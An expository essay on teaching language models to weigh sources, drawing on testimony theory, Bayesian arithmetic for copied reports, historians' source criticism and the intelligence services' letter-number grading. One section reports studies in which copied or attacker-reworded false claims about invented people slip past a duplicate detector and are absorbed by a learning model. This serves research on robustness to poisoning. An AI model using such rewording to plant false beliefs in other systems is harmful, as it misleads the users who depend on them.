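# Teaching language models to weigh sources with the methods of historians, intelligence services and medicine

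## Testimony, evidence and the two places where a model meets sources

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any claim that someone accepts, or might accept, because it comes from another person or a document. Examples include a friend's account of a match, a census table and an encyclopedia article. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers consider it an important source of knowledge, and perhaps the only one that could give people knowledge as broad as they think they have. A language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues, depends on testimony even more than people do, because it has not grown up seeing and touching things and nearly everything it takes in was written by someone.

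Three professions have written rules for deciding how far to believe a report. Historians trace documents back to their origins and do not count a copy as a second source, a method their textbooks set out in the 1890s under the name source criticism. Since the 1940s, intelligence services have graded reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Since 2000, medicine has had GRADE, which rates on four levels how close an estimated effect is likely to be to the true one. Researchers are now trying to make language models sensitive to where a claim comes from, and these older rules are an obvious place to look for guidance, although they were written for trained human readers.

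Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, describes two main camps. Reductionists, following David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is an unanswered reason for doubt. Non-reductionism seems to permit believing a random blogger about whom the reader knows nothing good or bad. Reductionism seems to forbid a traveller from believing a stranger who gives directions to the hotel. It also risks circularity when the hearer wants grounds for trusting testimony in general, because if Bill confirms what Alice said, someone then has to vouch for Bill. A model that has learned from text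 alone would struggle to escape this circle, since it can check documents only against other documents.

In practice the camps disagree less once the hearer knows something about the source. A web page nearly always includes some information about its source, even if only an address and a date, so the more pressing problem is how to use that information.

### A question about a herbal product

Suppose someone asks an assistant built on a language model whether a certain herbal product causes liver injury. In this invented case, a search turns up seven documents:

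- a small randomised trial, which the maker paid for: 200 people took either the product or a dummy pill, chance decided who got which, and nobody suffered a liver injury
- a registry, meaning a running health record, of 20,000 users, in which liver injury is more common than among people who do not take the product
- a blog post in which a hospital doctor describes three patients with liver injury who had taken it
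- articles on three news sites, all of which repeat the doctor's post
- a statement in which the maker denies that the product does any harm.

Five of the documents support the claim of harm and two oppose it. A reader has to ask three separate questions to see why this count is weak evidence.

Source reliability is how far a reader can trust a source in general, given its record, competence and motives. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, and includes the experts' interests and track records in the evidence a layperson can use. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap does not prove distortion, because companies may fund studies of drugs they already expect to do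 well, but it is reason enough to read a manufacturer's trial of its own drug with care.

A track record is harder for a layperson to use, since checking it seems to require already knowing the right answers. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens.

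Information credibility is how believable a particular report is, and it is judged separately from the source. A careful doctor may still write a less credible report if the patients' notes do not record exactly which product they took. If the maker had admitted the harm, most readers would find the admission very credible, although it came from the same source with the same motives as the denial. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) builds this separation into a test for language models. The test varies how often a source has been right before and, independently, the evidence itself, for instance by leaving out part of the identifier for the object that a photograph or log refers to.

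The last step is to judge how strong the evidence is when taken together, which requires knowing each report's lineage, the path from the original observation to the report. The news articles go back to the blog post. The trial and the denial both come from the maker. The registry and the doctor look independent, meaning that neither derives from the other and they share no common origin, but they overlap if the doctor's three patients are also among the 20,000 users.

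The origins also differ in which harms they could have revealed. If the product injures one user in a thousand, a trial in which a hundred people take it will show no injuries about nine times in ten, so finding none is weak evidence against a rare harm. A registry of 20,000 users would include about twenty such injuries. The registry's weakness is that users chose the product themselves, and some may have taken it because they already felt ill.

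### What a report is worth, and what a copy adds

Bayes' rule puts these judgments on one scale. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1/4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. As DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby point out on the forum LessWrong, the reader needs only that ratio, not the two probabilities behind it.

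Suppose the reader initially gives a 20% chance that the product injures the liver, and that the doctor would publish such a post 80% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by 4 gives odds of 1, so the reader's probability rises from 20% to 50%. If three more equally reliable doctors report the same thing, each with different patients and no knowledge of the others, each report multiplies the odds by 4 again. If those three reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 50%.

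| Reports | Odds, all independent | Belief, all independent | Belief, one report and copies of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 94.1% | 50% |
| 4 | 64 | 98.5% | 50% |

The right-hand column is the situation of the blog post and its three news articles. Goldman shows why it stays flat. Let H be the claim, X the first person's report of it and Y the second person's. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together splits into two factors:

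[P(X if H) / P(X if not H)] × [P(Y if X and H) / P(Y if X and not H)]

A site that repeats whatever the doctor posts will repeat it whether or not it is true. Both probabilities in the second factor are then 1, so the factor is 1 and only the doctor's own ratio is left. A site that repeats 40% of the doctor's posts, whether true or false, also adds nothing, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is 1. The second report adds support only if it was more likely to appear when the first was right than when it was wrong. If a site's editors call the hospital before publishing, for example, they might run the story 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The factor is then 1.5, and one such article raises belief in the claim from 50% to 60%.

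A source's motive affects the weight of its testimony in the same way. A maker whose product is harmless will almost always deny harm, but a maker whose product is harmful might also deny it 95 times in 100. The denial therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 0.95, lowering a 50% belief in harm to just under 49%.

All this assumes that the reader knows who copied whom. When the reader does not, the default assumption matters a great deal. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener may treat agreeing experts as independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman answered that independence is a poor assumption because people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third parties. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) denies the general principle behind Goldman's argument, that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. He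 finds an illegitimate assumption in the formal proof and defends, with qualifications, giving weight to the number of experts who agree. The second factor does cancel when the repeater is as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one. How often this happens is an empirical question, and editors who choose which stories to run may well favour true ones a little.

Reading two reports more closely will not always show whether they are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for a simple case (in computer security, a "Sybil" is one participant posing as many). Two reports support a claim that was as likely to be true as false beforehand, and each report is right with probability p. A reader's confidence in the claim should be p if the second report is a copy of the first, and p²/(p² + (1−p)²) if it is independent. When p is 0.7, these are 70% and about 84.5%. The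 text is identical in both situations, so any rule that uses only the text must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. Similar wording may suggest copying, but only information about where the reports came from can settle the question.

Many real cases fall between a pure copy and an independent report. Several people may each draw their own conclusions from one document, and pooling their readings cancels some of their slips while leaving the document's own errors untouched. In Bara's model of this, m reports are worth

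m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the share of each report's error that all of them have in common. Bara tried this out by having a small language model read invented memos and estimate a company's revenue. The errors in the memos alone gave a ρ of 0.33, at which 32 readings of one memo are worth slightly under three independent reports. The model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, and with that included the formula brings the 32 readings down to about 1.2. A calculation that treated all 32 as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. They contained it 26% of the time.

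### In training and in use

The seven documents about the herbal product may be in a language model's training data, or the model may read them while it answers.

In pretraining, the first stage of learning, a model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents while software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of material, often model answers or human ratings, to shape how the model responds. Retrieval happens during use, when the system searches for documents in response to a user's question and adds those it finds to the text the model reads before answering.

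During training, a developer can give some documents more influence than others or put a label, such as a web address, in front of each one. This is harder to do after training. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that models trained on text learn the patterns of testimony more reliably than its details. They retain some names and exact strings, but no general record of which document supported which claim. That would explain why a model can handle a well-documented field competently and still make up the quotations, identifiers and author lists a reader would use to check it.

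Reynolds makes two more points relevant to choosing training data. Dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as persistent as those of a scientific literature, since both are abundant text. A correction made after training ends cannot affect the model's answers unless the model is given it. These are philosophical arguments about how training works, and Reynolds presents the pattern of failures as a prediction to test.

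In use, a model can read the documents themselves, often with their addresses and dates, but they may contradict each other or what the model learned in training. Researchers call both cases knowledge conflicts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces conflicts among retrieved documents to ambiguous names, outdated pages and falsehoods. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) names two things a model should do when new information challenges its answer. It should move its answer further when the source is more reliable, which the paper calls source discernment, and when the new claim would bring the answer closer to the truth, which it calls truth discernment. Retrieval can also fail before the model weighs anything. Reynolds mentions outdated indexes, passages cut off halfway, and passages that match the question's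 wording but miss its subject.

Copies are common and cause trouble at both points. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many of the matching articles were missing from it. But the detector also makes mistakes. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 123 reflected real dependence, mostly agency stories, shared ownership and licensed content.

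Metales and colleagues tested models in use by showing them false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three word-for-word reprints under different outlets' names. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant rise in the same test, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it examined strongly discounted exact repetition.

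To study training, Metales and colleagues simulated a small model that keeps learning from a stream of news, while a second model, the gatekeeper, decided which claims it could learn. When phi4 was the gatekeeper and saw every report, the learner absorbed 83% of the copied lies about invented people. When phi4 saw only one report from each group of detected copies, the learner absorbed 51%. The method did not help against copies that an attacker had reworded, because the detector missed them all. Without a gatekeeper, the learner absorbed 86% of these lies when trained on every copy of a claim and 83% when trained on each claim once, so in this simulation the number of copies mattered mainly because it affected the gatekeeper.

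## Historians' source criticism from the 1890s onward

Source criticism, the procedure historians use to decide what a document can prove, took shape in German universities in the nineteenth century. Leopold von Ranke, who announced in 1824 that he wanted only to show how things had really been, made his name partly by tracing the sources of famous Renaissance historians. Ernst Bernheim collected the rules in a large textbook, *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode*, in 1889. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), two historians at the Sorbonne, gave a shorter and livelier account in *Introduction to the Study of History*, the English edition of a handbook they had published in French in 1898. They wrote it for new students and expected their readers' instincts to be wrong at nearly every step.

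Langlois and Seignobos worry most about readers' instinct to believe whatever they find in a document until another document contradicts it. They want the historian to begin with doubt and to accept a statement only for a positive reason, which puts them close to the reductionists in the philosophers' dispute about testimony. They divide the work into two parts. In external criticism, the historian finds out who made a document, when and where, and from what earlier material. In internal criticism, the historian asks what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was in a position to know.

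### Where a document comes from

By itself, the name on a document is weak evidence of who wrote it. In the 1860s Denis Vrain-Lucas sold the French mathematician Michel Chasles forged letters signed with the names of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene. Historians therefore check whether the handwriting, the language, the official formulas and the events mentioned in the text fit the supposed author. A poem in eleventh-century handwriting cannot be by Saint Bonaventura, who was born in 1221, even if a scribe put his name on it.

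Asking what earlier material a source drew on led historians to a method for detecting copies. The simplest case is a text whose original has disappeared. Suppose twenty copies survive, eighteen with one wording of a passage and two with another. If scribes made seventeen of the eighteen by copying the remaining one, the more common wording rests on a single manuscript. The editor then can't decide by counting copies and has to compare the two wordings on their merits.

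Shared mistakes are the evidence for who copied whom. Scribes who worked separately from a sound original are very unlikely to make the same slips in the same places, so copies with the same errors must derive from one another or from a common ancestor. Agreement on the correct text is much weaker evidence of copying, since any careful scribe would produce it. An editor can use the shared errors to draw a family tree of the manuscripts, set aside any whose source survives, and reconstruct the lost original from the rest.

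Historians count three chronicles of an event as one source if two of the chroniclers copied the third. Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to an examiner who sees that two candidates sitting side by side have made the same mistakes, and identifies the copyist by the errors that only the neighbour's paper can explain. Tracing copied passages lowered the standing of some famous books. The *Flores historiarum*, perhaps the most popular English chronicle of the Middle Ages, turned out to come almost entirely from two earlier writers. Editors in Germany and England began to print borrowed passages in small type and original ones in larger type, so that readers could see at a glance which sentences had value as independent evidence.

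Historians who check the origin of documents mostly learn which ones to discard, and a genuine document may still be full of errors. Langlois and Seignobos complain that the word "authentic", which refers only to a document's origin, leads readers to trust its contents. They also warn against too much enthusiasm for such checks. The Jesuit scholar Jean Hardouin, for example, convinced himself that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace.

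### Why an author may be wrong

Internal criticism starts with what the author, writing in that place and period, would have meant by the words. The statement may still be false, because the author may have lied or made an honest mistake.

Langlois and Seignobos tell historians to judge each statement in a document separately. They forbid what most people do, which is to sort authors into the trustworthy and the untrustworthy and believe everything the trustworthy ones wrote. Each statement results from a separate act of observing and writing, so any of them may be false while its neighbours are true. In a record of a sale, for example, the historian judges the date, place, seller, buyer, object and price separately. Knowing how reliable the author is helps the historian decide which errors to look for, but it does not settle whether any particular statement is credible.

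Tone is no guide either. Actors and practised liars sound more sincere than honest people who hesitate, and a wealth of detail may show only a lively imagination. The historian relies instead on a fixed list of questions. Langlois and Seignobos give six reasons to doubt an author's good faith:

- the author wanted something from the reader, whether for personal gain or for a family, party or church
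- a rule or an official form required a false statement, as when the minutes of a meeting list people who had already left
- the author liked or hated the group, person or doctrine in question
- the author was vain, though people are vain about different things: Charles IX of France falsely boasted of having organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre
- the author wanted to please the public or avoid shocking it, as when newly elected medieval churchmen protested, by convention, that they were unworthy
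- the author wanted to tell a good story, and so invented speeches, added picturesque numbers or packed scattered events into one scene.

Four more questions concern accuracy. The author may have been a poor observer because of an illusion, a prejudice or a leading question. The author may have been badly placed: too far away, too busy fighting, too ignorant of the subject, or too late in writing things down. Langlois and Seignobos think delay matters most, and they treat memoirs written years afterwards as second-hand documents even when the author was there. The author may not have bothered to look, which is common when an official fills in a form or a reporter writes up a ceremony from its programme. Finally, the fact may be one that nobody could observe directly, such as a secret, a nation's customs or the number of dead in a battle. The author must then have inferred it, and the historian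 asks from what data and how carefully.

The same reasoning also gives historians grounds to trust a statement. A lie is less likely when the statement harms the author's own cause, when the public could easily have exposed it, or when the author mentions the matter in passing and has no stake in it. Error is less likely when the fact is very large, such as the existence of a city or a long war. People also seldom report something they find incredible unless they have seen it. The admission against interest is the easiest of these signs to misuse. Charles IX's boast looks like a confession to a modern reader, so historians can rely on this sign only when they know what impression the author wanted to make.

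All these questions assume that the author saw the events he describes, but in nearly every document most of the statements come from someone else. Even a general who describes his own battle is largely repeating what his officers told him. The historian then has to ask who told the author, who told that person, and so on back to the first observer, because it is that observer's honesty and accuracy that matter. Old collections of Arab traditions allow this because they list the people who passed on each story. Elsewhere the documents needed to trace a statement are usually missing, and the search ends with an anonymous source.

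When that happens, the historian can still look for a bias shared by all the informants, and can ask whether the story was passed on in writing, which fixes a statement, or by word of mouth, which changes it with each teller. Langlois and Seignobos reject legends entirely as evidence of events. They also reject removing the miracles and keeping the rest, which they compare to cutting Puss in Boots out of the fairy tale and treating his master, the Marquis of Carabas, as a historical figure.

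These historians held that an intermediary can preserve or spoil a statement but never improve it. They therefore welcomed a passage whose style clashes with the rest of a chronicle, because the chronicler probably copied it from an older document without thinking. If a news editor called the hospital before repeating a doctor's post, they would count only what the hospital told her as added evidence, since that is a new observation. They would give her no credit for good judgement in choosing which posts to repeat.

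### Comparing statements

By this point the historian has a set of single statements, each labelled in words: worthless, open to suspicion, probably true, very probably true, or of unknown value. None of them is an established fact yet. If only Thucydides reports something, the historian may write only that Thucydides reports it. Langlois and Seignobos note that ignoring this rule absurdly makes the wars of the Medes, which only Herodotus describes, look more certain than the French Revolution, which hundreds of witnesses describe and dispute.

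When two statements conflict, the historian first checks that they concern the same moment, place and people. If they do, at least one is false, and the historian does not look for a compromise between them. The historian rejects a suspect statement if the conflicting one is very probably true. If both are suspect, or if several suspect statements contradict a single sound one, the historian draws no conclusion.

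Historians need to be as careful when sources agree as when they conflict. A hundred copies of a statement count as one observation, which also follows from the arithmetic of likelihood ratios. It is harder to decide what to assume when nobody knows who copied whom. Pollock would presume independence, whereas Langlois and Seignobos treat agreement as inconclusive until someone has shown that the statements are independent. To show this, they require different documents by different authors who belonged to different groups and worked under different conditions. Witnesses who share an interest or prejudice fail this test, even if they never met.

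A historian who follows this default will leave many real events unproven, and will give no weight to the second of two honest, separate reports until someone has traced both. That is tolerable in history, where authors copied freely for centuries and a scholar may leave a question open. The default is less suitable for a patient who has to decide today whether to keep taking a product.

Langlois and Seignobos also hold that partial agreement proves more than perfect agreement. Two people who watch the same riot notice different things and tell them in a different order, so accounts that match in every detail probably come from one observation. Accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are better evidence for those points. The rule works for detailed stories but not for simple facts, since two laboratories that test the same blood sample separately should report the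 same number. A copyist can also exploit the rule by changing details to hide the copying. Langlois and Seignobos mention this trick in a footnote but don't pursue it. The reworded copies that the duplicate detector of Metales and colleagues missed would also pass for partial agreement.

Weakly supported facts can also strengthen each other by fitting together. The dates and places in a king's itinerary may each be doubtful, but they become convincing if they form a journey he could have made. Langlois and Seignobos admit they have no precise rule for how closely facts must be connected before they support each other.

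### A milder summary and the later textbooks

A seven-step summary of the method, from a 2001 handbook by Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, circulates under the names of Bernheim and of Langlois and Seignobos. Much of it does not match what Langlois and Seignobos wrote, though some of it may owe more to Bernheim.

| Step in the summary | Position of Langlois and Seignobos |
|---|---|
| If all sources agree, the event is proven | Agreement is inconclusive until the historian has shown independence |
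| A majority of sources does not decide the matter | The same: weigh statements, do not count them |
| If outside evidence confirms parts of a source, trust the whole | The opposite: judge every statement separately |
| When two sources disagree, prefer the expert or the eyewitness | Prefer the statement with fewer grounds for suspicion; if both are suspect, draw no conclusion |
| Prefer eyewitnesses, above all on matters that were easy to observe and widely known | Similar, but eyewitnesses face the same questions about honesty and accuracy |
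| Two independent sources that agree strengthen each other | The same, with a strict test of independence |
| If nothing else decides, choose the version closest to common sense | Draw no conclusion |

The summary allows more trust in sources than the book does, especially in its first and third rows. Langlois and Seignobos had already warned against the credulity of the first step, though later authors are commonly credited with overcoming it.

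Langlois and Seignobos distrusted common sense because what seems improbable depends on the reader. They cite a king of Siam who refused to believe in ice. But when documents conflicted with established science, they trusted the science. Thousands of people swore that they had seen the devil, but historians reject his existence while accepting that of the Athenian tyrant Pisistratus, whom no contemporary left a word about having seen. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior odds of the devil are so low that testimony cannot make his existence probable. Langlois and Seignobos describe the devil's witnesses as independent, but by their own test they were wrong to do so, because people who all grew up fearing the devil share a prejudice.

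Twentieth-century textbooks kept most of this and relaxed some of it. In *Understanding History*, Louis Gottschalk says the historian must establish the credibility of each particular in a document separately, whatever the author's general credibility. But he lets general credibility supply a starting probability, which is close to the prior odds in Bayes' rule. He also shows how a dubious document can yield a safe fact. An advertisement claiming that any reliable grocer sells A and B Coffee at the unusual price of fifty cents a pound is poor evidence about the grocers and the price, but good evidence that a brand called A and B Coffee exists. Gottschalk is willing to use hearsay, which a court might exclude, once the historian has asked whose testimony it repeats and how accurately.

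Gilbert Garraghan (1946) organized source criticism into six questions about a source's date, place, author, earlier material, original form and credibility. He also readmitted oral tradition as evidence. He would accept a tradition if several separate chains of witnesses had passed it down unbroken, or if it concerned an important public event, was generally believed, and had gone unchallenged by those with reason to object. He suggested a limit of about 150 years. R. J. Shafer (1974) turned the questions about honesty and accuracy into a checklist for eyewitnesses, covering their senses, position, command of the language, any intimidation, the delay before they wrote and their intended audience.

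In Scandinavia, Torsten Thurén (1997) and Sebastian Olden-Jørgensen (1998) put more weight on the type of source. They trust relics, which are physical traces such as a fingerprint, more than narratives, which are people's statements. Among narratives, they prefer those closest to the event, and they prefer eyewitness accounts to hearsay. If a source has a motive for slanting its account, which they call its tendency, they advise the historian to balance it with a source that has the opposite motive. Ranking sources by type is much quicker than questioning every statement, but it is also coarser. An eyewitness account written forty years later still ranks above hearsay, although Langlois and Seignobos would have treated such a memoir with special distrust.

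### Historians at work

These textbooks describe how historians ought to read. In *Historical Problem Solving*, the educational psychologist Sam Wineburg (1991) studied what they do in practice. He had eight historians and eight high-school seniors think aloud while they studied texts and pictures of the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began on 19 April 1775. The eight texts, which contradicted one another, included eyewitness accounts, a newspaper report, a passage from a school textbook and an excerpt from a novel. Half of the historians specialised in other subjects, such as Japan or the Middle Ages. The students were strong and had taken four years of history courses.

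A companion article, *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991), reports that the historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. The historians also agreed more with one another when ranking the texts by trustworthiness. In an article for the American Historical Association, AHA (1992), Wineburg gave the average correlation between rankings as 0.65 among the historians and 0.14 among the students, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

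All eight historians gave first or second place to the diary of a British officer who admitted that he had lost control of his men. No student ranked it that high. The historians placed the textbook last, below the novel, because its story of farmers who stood their ground contradicts the accounts from both sides. Three students ranked the textbook at or near the top.

Knowledge of the period does not explain the gap between the historians and the students. On a quiz about the Revolution, the historians from other fields averaged 35%, and two of the students beat one of the historians. The historians did better partly because they kept track of which source each detail came from. One historian read that the colonists had stood in "regular order", remembered an earlier description of their formation, and went back to find it. That description came from the novel, so the historian rejected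 it. One student distrusted the novel at first, but parts of it still ended up in his picture of the battle. Reynolds predicts that language models will lose track of sources in a similar way.

Wineburg's study shows that historians have a way of reading that goes beyond knowing the facts, but not that their judgements were right, since there is no agreed account of the battle and people with the same training may share the same mistakes. He also describes two historians, one of them from a pilot study, who read class contempt into the word "peasants" in the diary of Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale. In 1775 the word could simply mean people who worked the land, and Wineburg leaves open what Stiles intended.

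For *Historical Thinking* (2017), Cowgill and Waring gave the same documents to seven social studies teachers and six students at a highly ranked American high school. All the students had passed an advanced history exam that includes an essay based on documents. Cowgill and Waring concluded that both the teachers and the students lacked the skills for this kind of inquiry. Schools do try to teach these skills. In one lesson from the Digital Inquiry Group, pupils weigh competing accounts of who fired first at Lexington.

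Judging a website tests these habits differently, because the reader can leave the site to look up its owner. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judge live websites. Participants could go anywhere on the internet, and the researchers scored their conclusions.

In one task, the participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task used a site about the minimum wage, owned by an organisation that calls itself a nonprofit research institute but was created by a public relations firm that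 lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In a third task, the participants had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against teacher tenure in California.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Conclusion about the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Conclusion about the wage site, before a hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
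| Found the firm behind the wage site | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Conclusion about the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians did not clearly choose either organisation, and 60% of the students preferred the College. The fact-checkers succeeded by using what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, opened new tabs, and found out what others had written about the organisation before returning to the article. Most historians stayed on the page and read the article. Seven of the ten historians commented on its references, which they took as a sign of quality, and several trusted the logo or the .org address.

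In Langlois and Seignobos's terms, the fact-checkers began with external criticism, which most of the historians skipped. One fact-checker traced a second-hand statement back to its observer. An online encyclopedia of lobbying groups quoted a reporter who had visited the wage institute's supposed office and seen no sign of the institute. The fact-checker followed the citation to a radio story and found the quotation there, all in a little over two minutes. Some historians tried to do the same but lacked the technique. Another historian's training misled him into spending almost three minutes on a court filing, a primary source that did not name the lawsuit's backer.

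Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that the samples were small, the time limits short and the setting artificial. On the lawsuit task, the follow-up tests found a clear difference only between fact-checkers and students. The scoring also favoured lateral reading, because people scored higher for discovering who was behind a site. The study is good evidence that lateral reading is a quick way to find this out, but weaker evidence about judging the claims on the page, which may be true whoever paid for them. A lateral reader also depends on encyclopedias and newspapers, and needs to know which of these to trust and whether they have copied each other.

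### The herbal product again

A historian who received the seven documents about the herbal product would start by using other sources to check whether the blogger works at a hospital, who runs the registry, and who besides the maker was involved in the trial. The historian would also compare the three news articles with the blogger's post and set them aside, because they give its details in the same order and repeat its mistakes, such as a misspelt product name. That leaves four documents, two of which come from the maker.

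The doctor's post then divides into statements of very different quality. The doctor could establish from blood tests that three patients had damaged livers. The claim that they had taken this product is second-hand, since the doctor presumably learned it from the patients, perhaps by asking a leading question. The claim that the product caused the damage is an inference. Notes from the day of each visit would be better evidence than a recollection months later.

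The maker's interest is a reason to doubt its trial, but parts of the report may still be true. A historian would ask whether anyone tested the participants' blood or the researchers only waited for complaints. If the same paper reported a side effect unwelcome to the maker, that sentence would deserve more trust than the rest. The denial is evidence only of what the maker wants the public to believe. The people who run the registry have no obvious motive to mislead, but its totals are only as accurate as the forms that busy people fill in.

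The trial and the registry may both be accurate, even though they seem to contradict each other, because the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm. There is therefore no need to settle on a position between them. The doctor and the registry have little in common except that both report liver injury in some users. Langlois and Seignobos value this kind of agreement, but they would still withhold a verdict until someone had checked that the three patients are not among the registry's 20,000.

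Even then, the historian could establish only that liver injuries have occurred among users. The method is for finding out what happened, and it has no tools for determining whether the product caused the injuries, since some users may already have felt ill, or for estimating how often the harm occurs.

### Limits of the method

The verbal labels have no defined strength, so two historians who both call a statement "probably true" may mean different things. The lists also give no rule for combining the answers to their questions when, for example, an author had a motive to lie and wrote ten years after the event but admitted something embarrassing. Langlois and Seignobos expect a practised reader to form "a single impression" from the answers. Other people can't inspect that impression, even if it is sound.

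Historians also get little feedback. A historian who judges a statement in a medieval chronicle probably true may never find out whether it was, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. The handbooks contain no procedure for recording how often statements with a given label proved true, so no one knows how well calibrated the labels are. Wineburg could not measure how often historians were right about Lexington, only how far they agreed.

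The full procedure is also slow. Langlois and Seignobos estimate that a reader will apply the list of questions more than a hundred times on every page. They say that practice makes this quick and unconscious, just as a fencer performs a movement faster than anyone can describe it. They want every statement examined, so they give no rule for choosing among statements, which a reader short of time would still have to do.

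## The intelligence services' two-part rating from the 1940s onward

Intelligence services need a faster method than the historians' list of questions. An officer who collects reports from informants or intercepted signals has to pass them on quickly, often to an analyst who has had no contact with the source. During the Second World War, the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed a code for this purpose, usually called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. On a report marked "B2", the letter means that the source is usually reliable, and the number means that the officer thinks the information is probably true. As Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) recount in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, the US Army and NATO later adopted the code, and NATO kept it in its 2016 doctrine.

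### The letters and the numbers

The wording of the levels has changed slightly over the years. The US Army prints its own version in an appendix to the field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006). *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives the levels of source reliability as follows.

| Letter | Label | Doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency | Track record |
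|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | None | Complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor | Valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some | Has provided valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant | Has provided valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks all three qualities | Invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement | No basis for a judgement |

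The levels of information credibility are:

| Number | Label | Confirmation | Fit with other information on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | By other independent sources | Consistent |
| 2 | Probably true | None | Consistent |
| 3 | Possibly true | None | Agrees with some of it |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | None, but possible | There is no other information |
| 5 | Improbable | None | Other information contradicts it |
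| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement | No basis for a judgement |

The letter depends on the source's track record and on any doubt about the source's identity, honesty and competence. The number depends on how well the report fits what the officer already knows. The number labels refer to truth, but their definitions refer to agreement with existing information, so a correct report that overturned what everyone believed would at first be rated 5.

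Some neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. C and D describe sources with the same track record and differ only in the degree of doubt. A 4 is for a report on a subject about which nothing else is known, which is nearly the definition of a 6. NATO's 2003 wording was a little more specific and reserved the 6 for information that cannot be compared with any known behaviour of the target.

F and 6 come last, but they are not the lowest grades. An officer gives an E to a source whose past reports were bad, and an F to a source who is new or has never reported anything relevant. A 5 means that other information contradicts the report, and a 6 means that the officer has nothing to compare it with. An analyst who treats F as worse than E will discard a new informant's reports, even though that informant may turn out to be excellent.

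Officers have made the mistake of treating F much as if it were one step below E. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, had US Army captains guess a report's number from its letter alone. When the source had an F, the captains who saw any connection between the two ratings put the chance of a 1 at 9% and the chance of a 5 at 21%. Icard cites more recent experiments in which people came closer to the intended meaning, as the average probability they attached to F and 6 fell between the favourable grades and the unfavourable ones.

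### Two separate judgements

NATO's doctrine requires officers to judge the source and the information independently. One good reason is that the analyst will use both ratings. Suppose an officer gives a report a 2 only because it came from a good source. An analyst who reads "B2" as a good source and a plausible report may then count the source's reputation twice. If that reputation justifies a likelihood ratio of 4, counting it twice raises a belief from 50% to 94% instead of the correct 80%.

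Separate ratings also show when a source's reliability and a report's credibility disagree, which a single middling grade would hide. An A5 is a report from a trusted source that contradicts everything else, so an analyst might ask whether someone has misled the source. An E1 is a report from an unreliable source that other people confirm, so the analyst might ask whether the confirmation is genuine.

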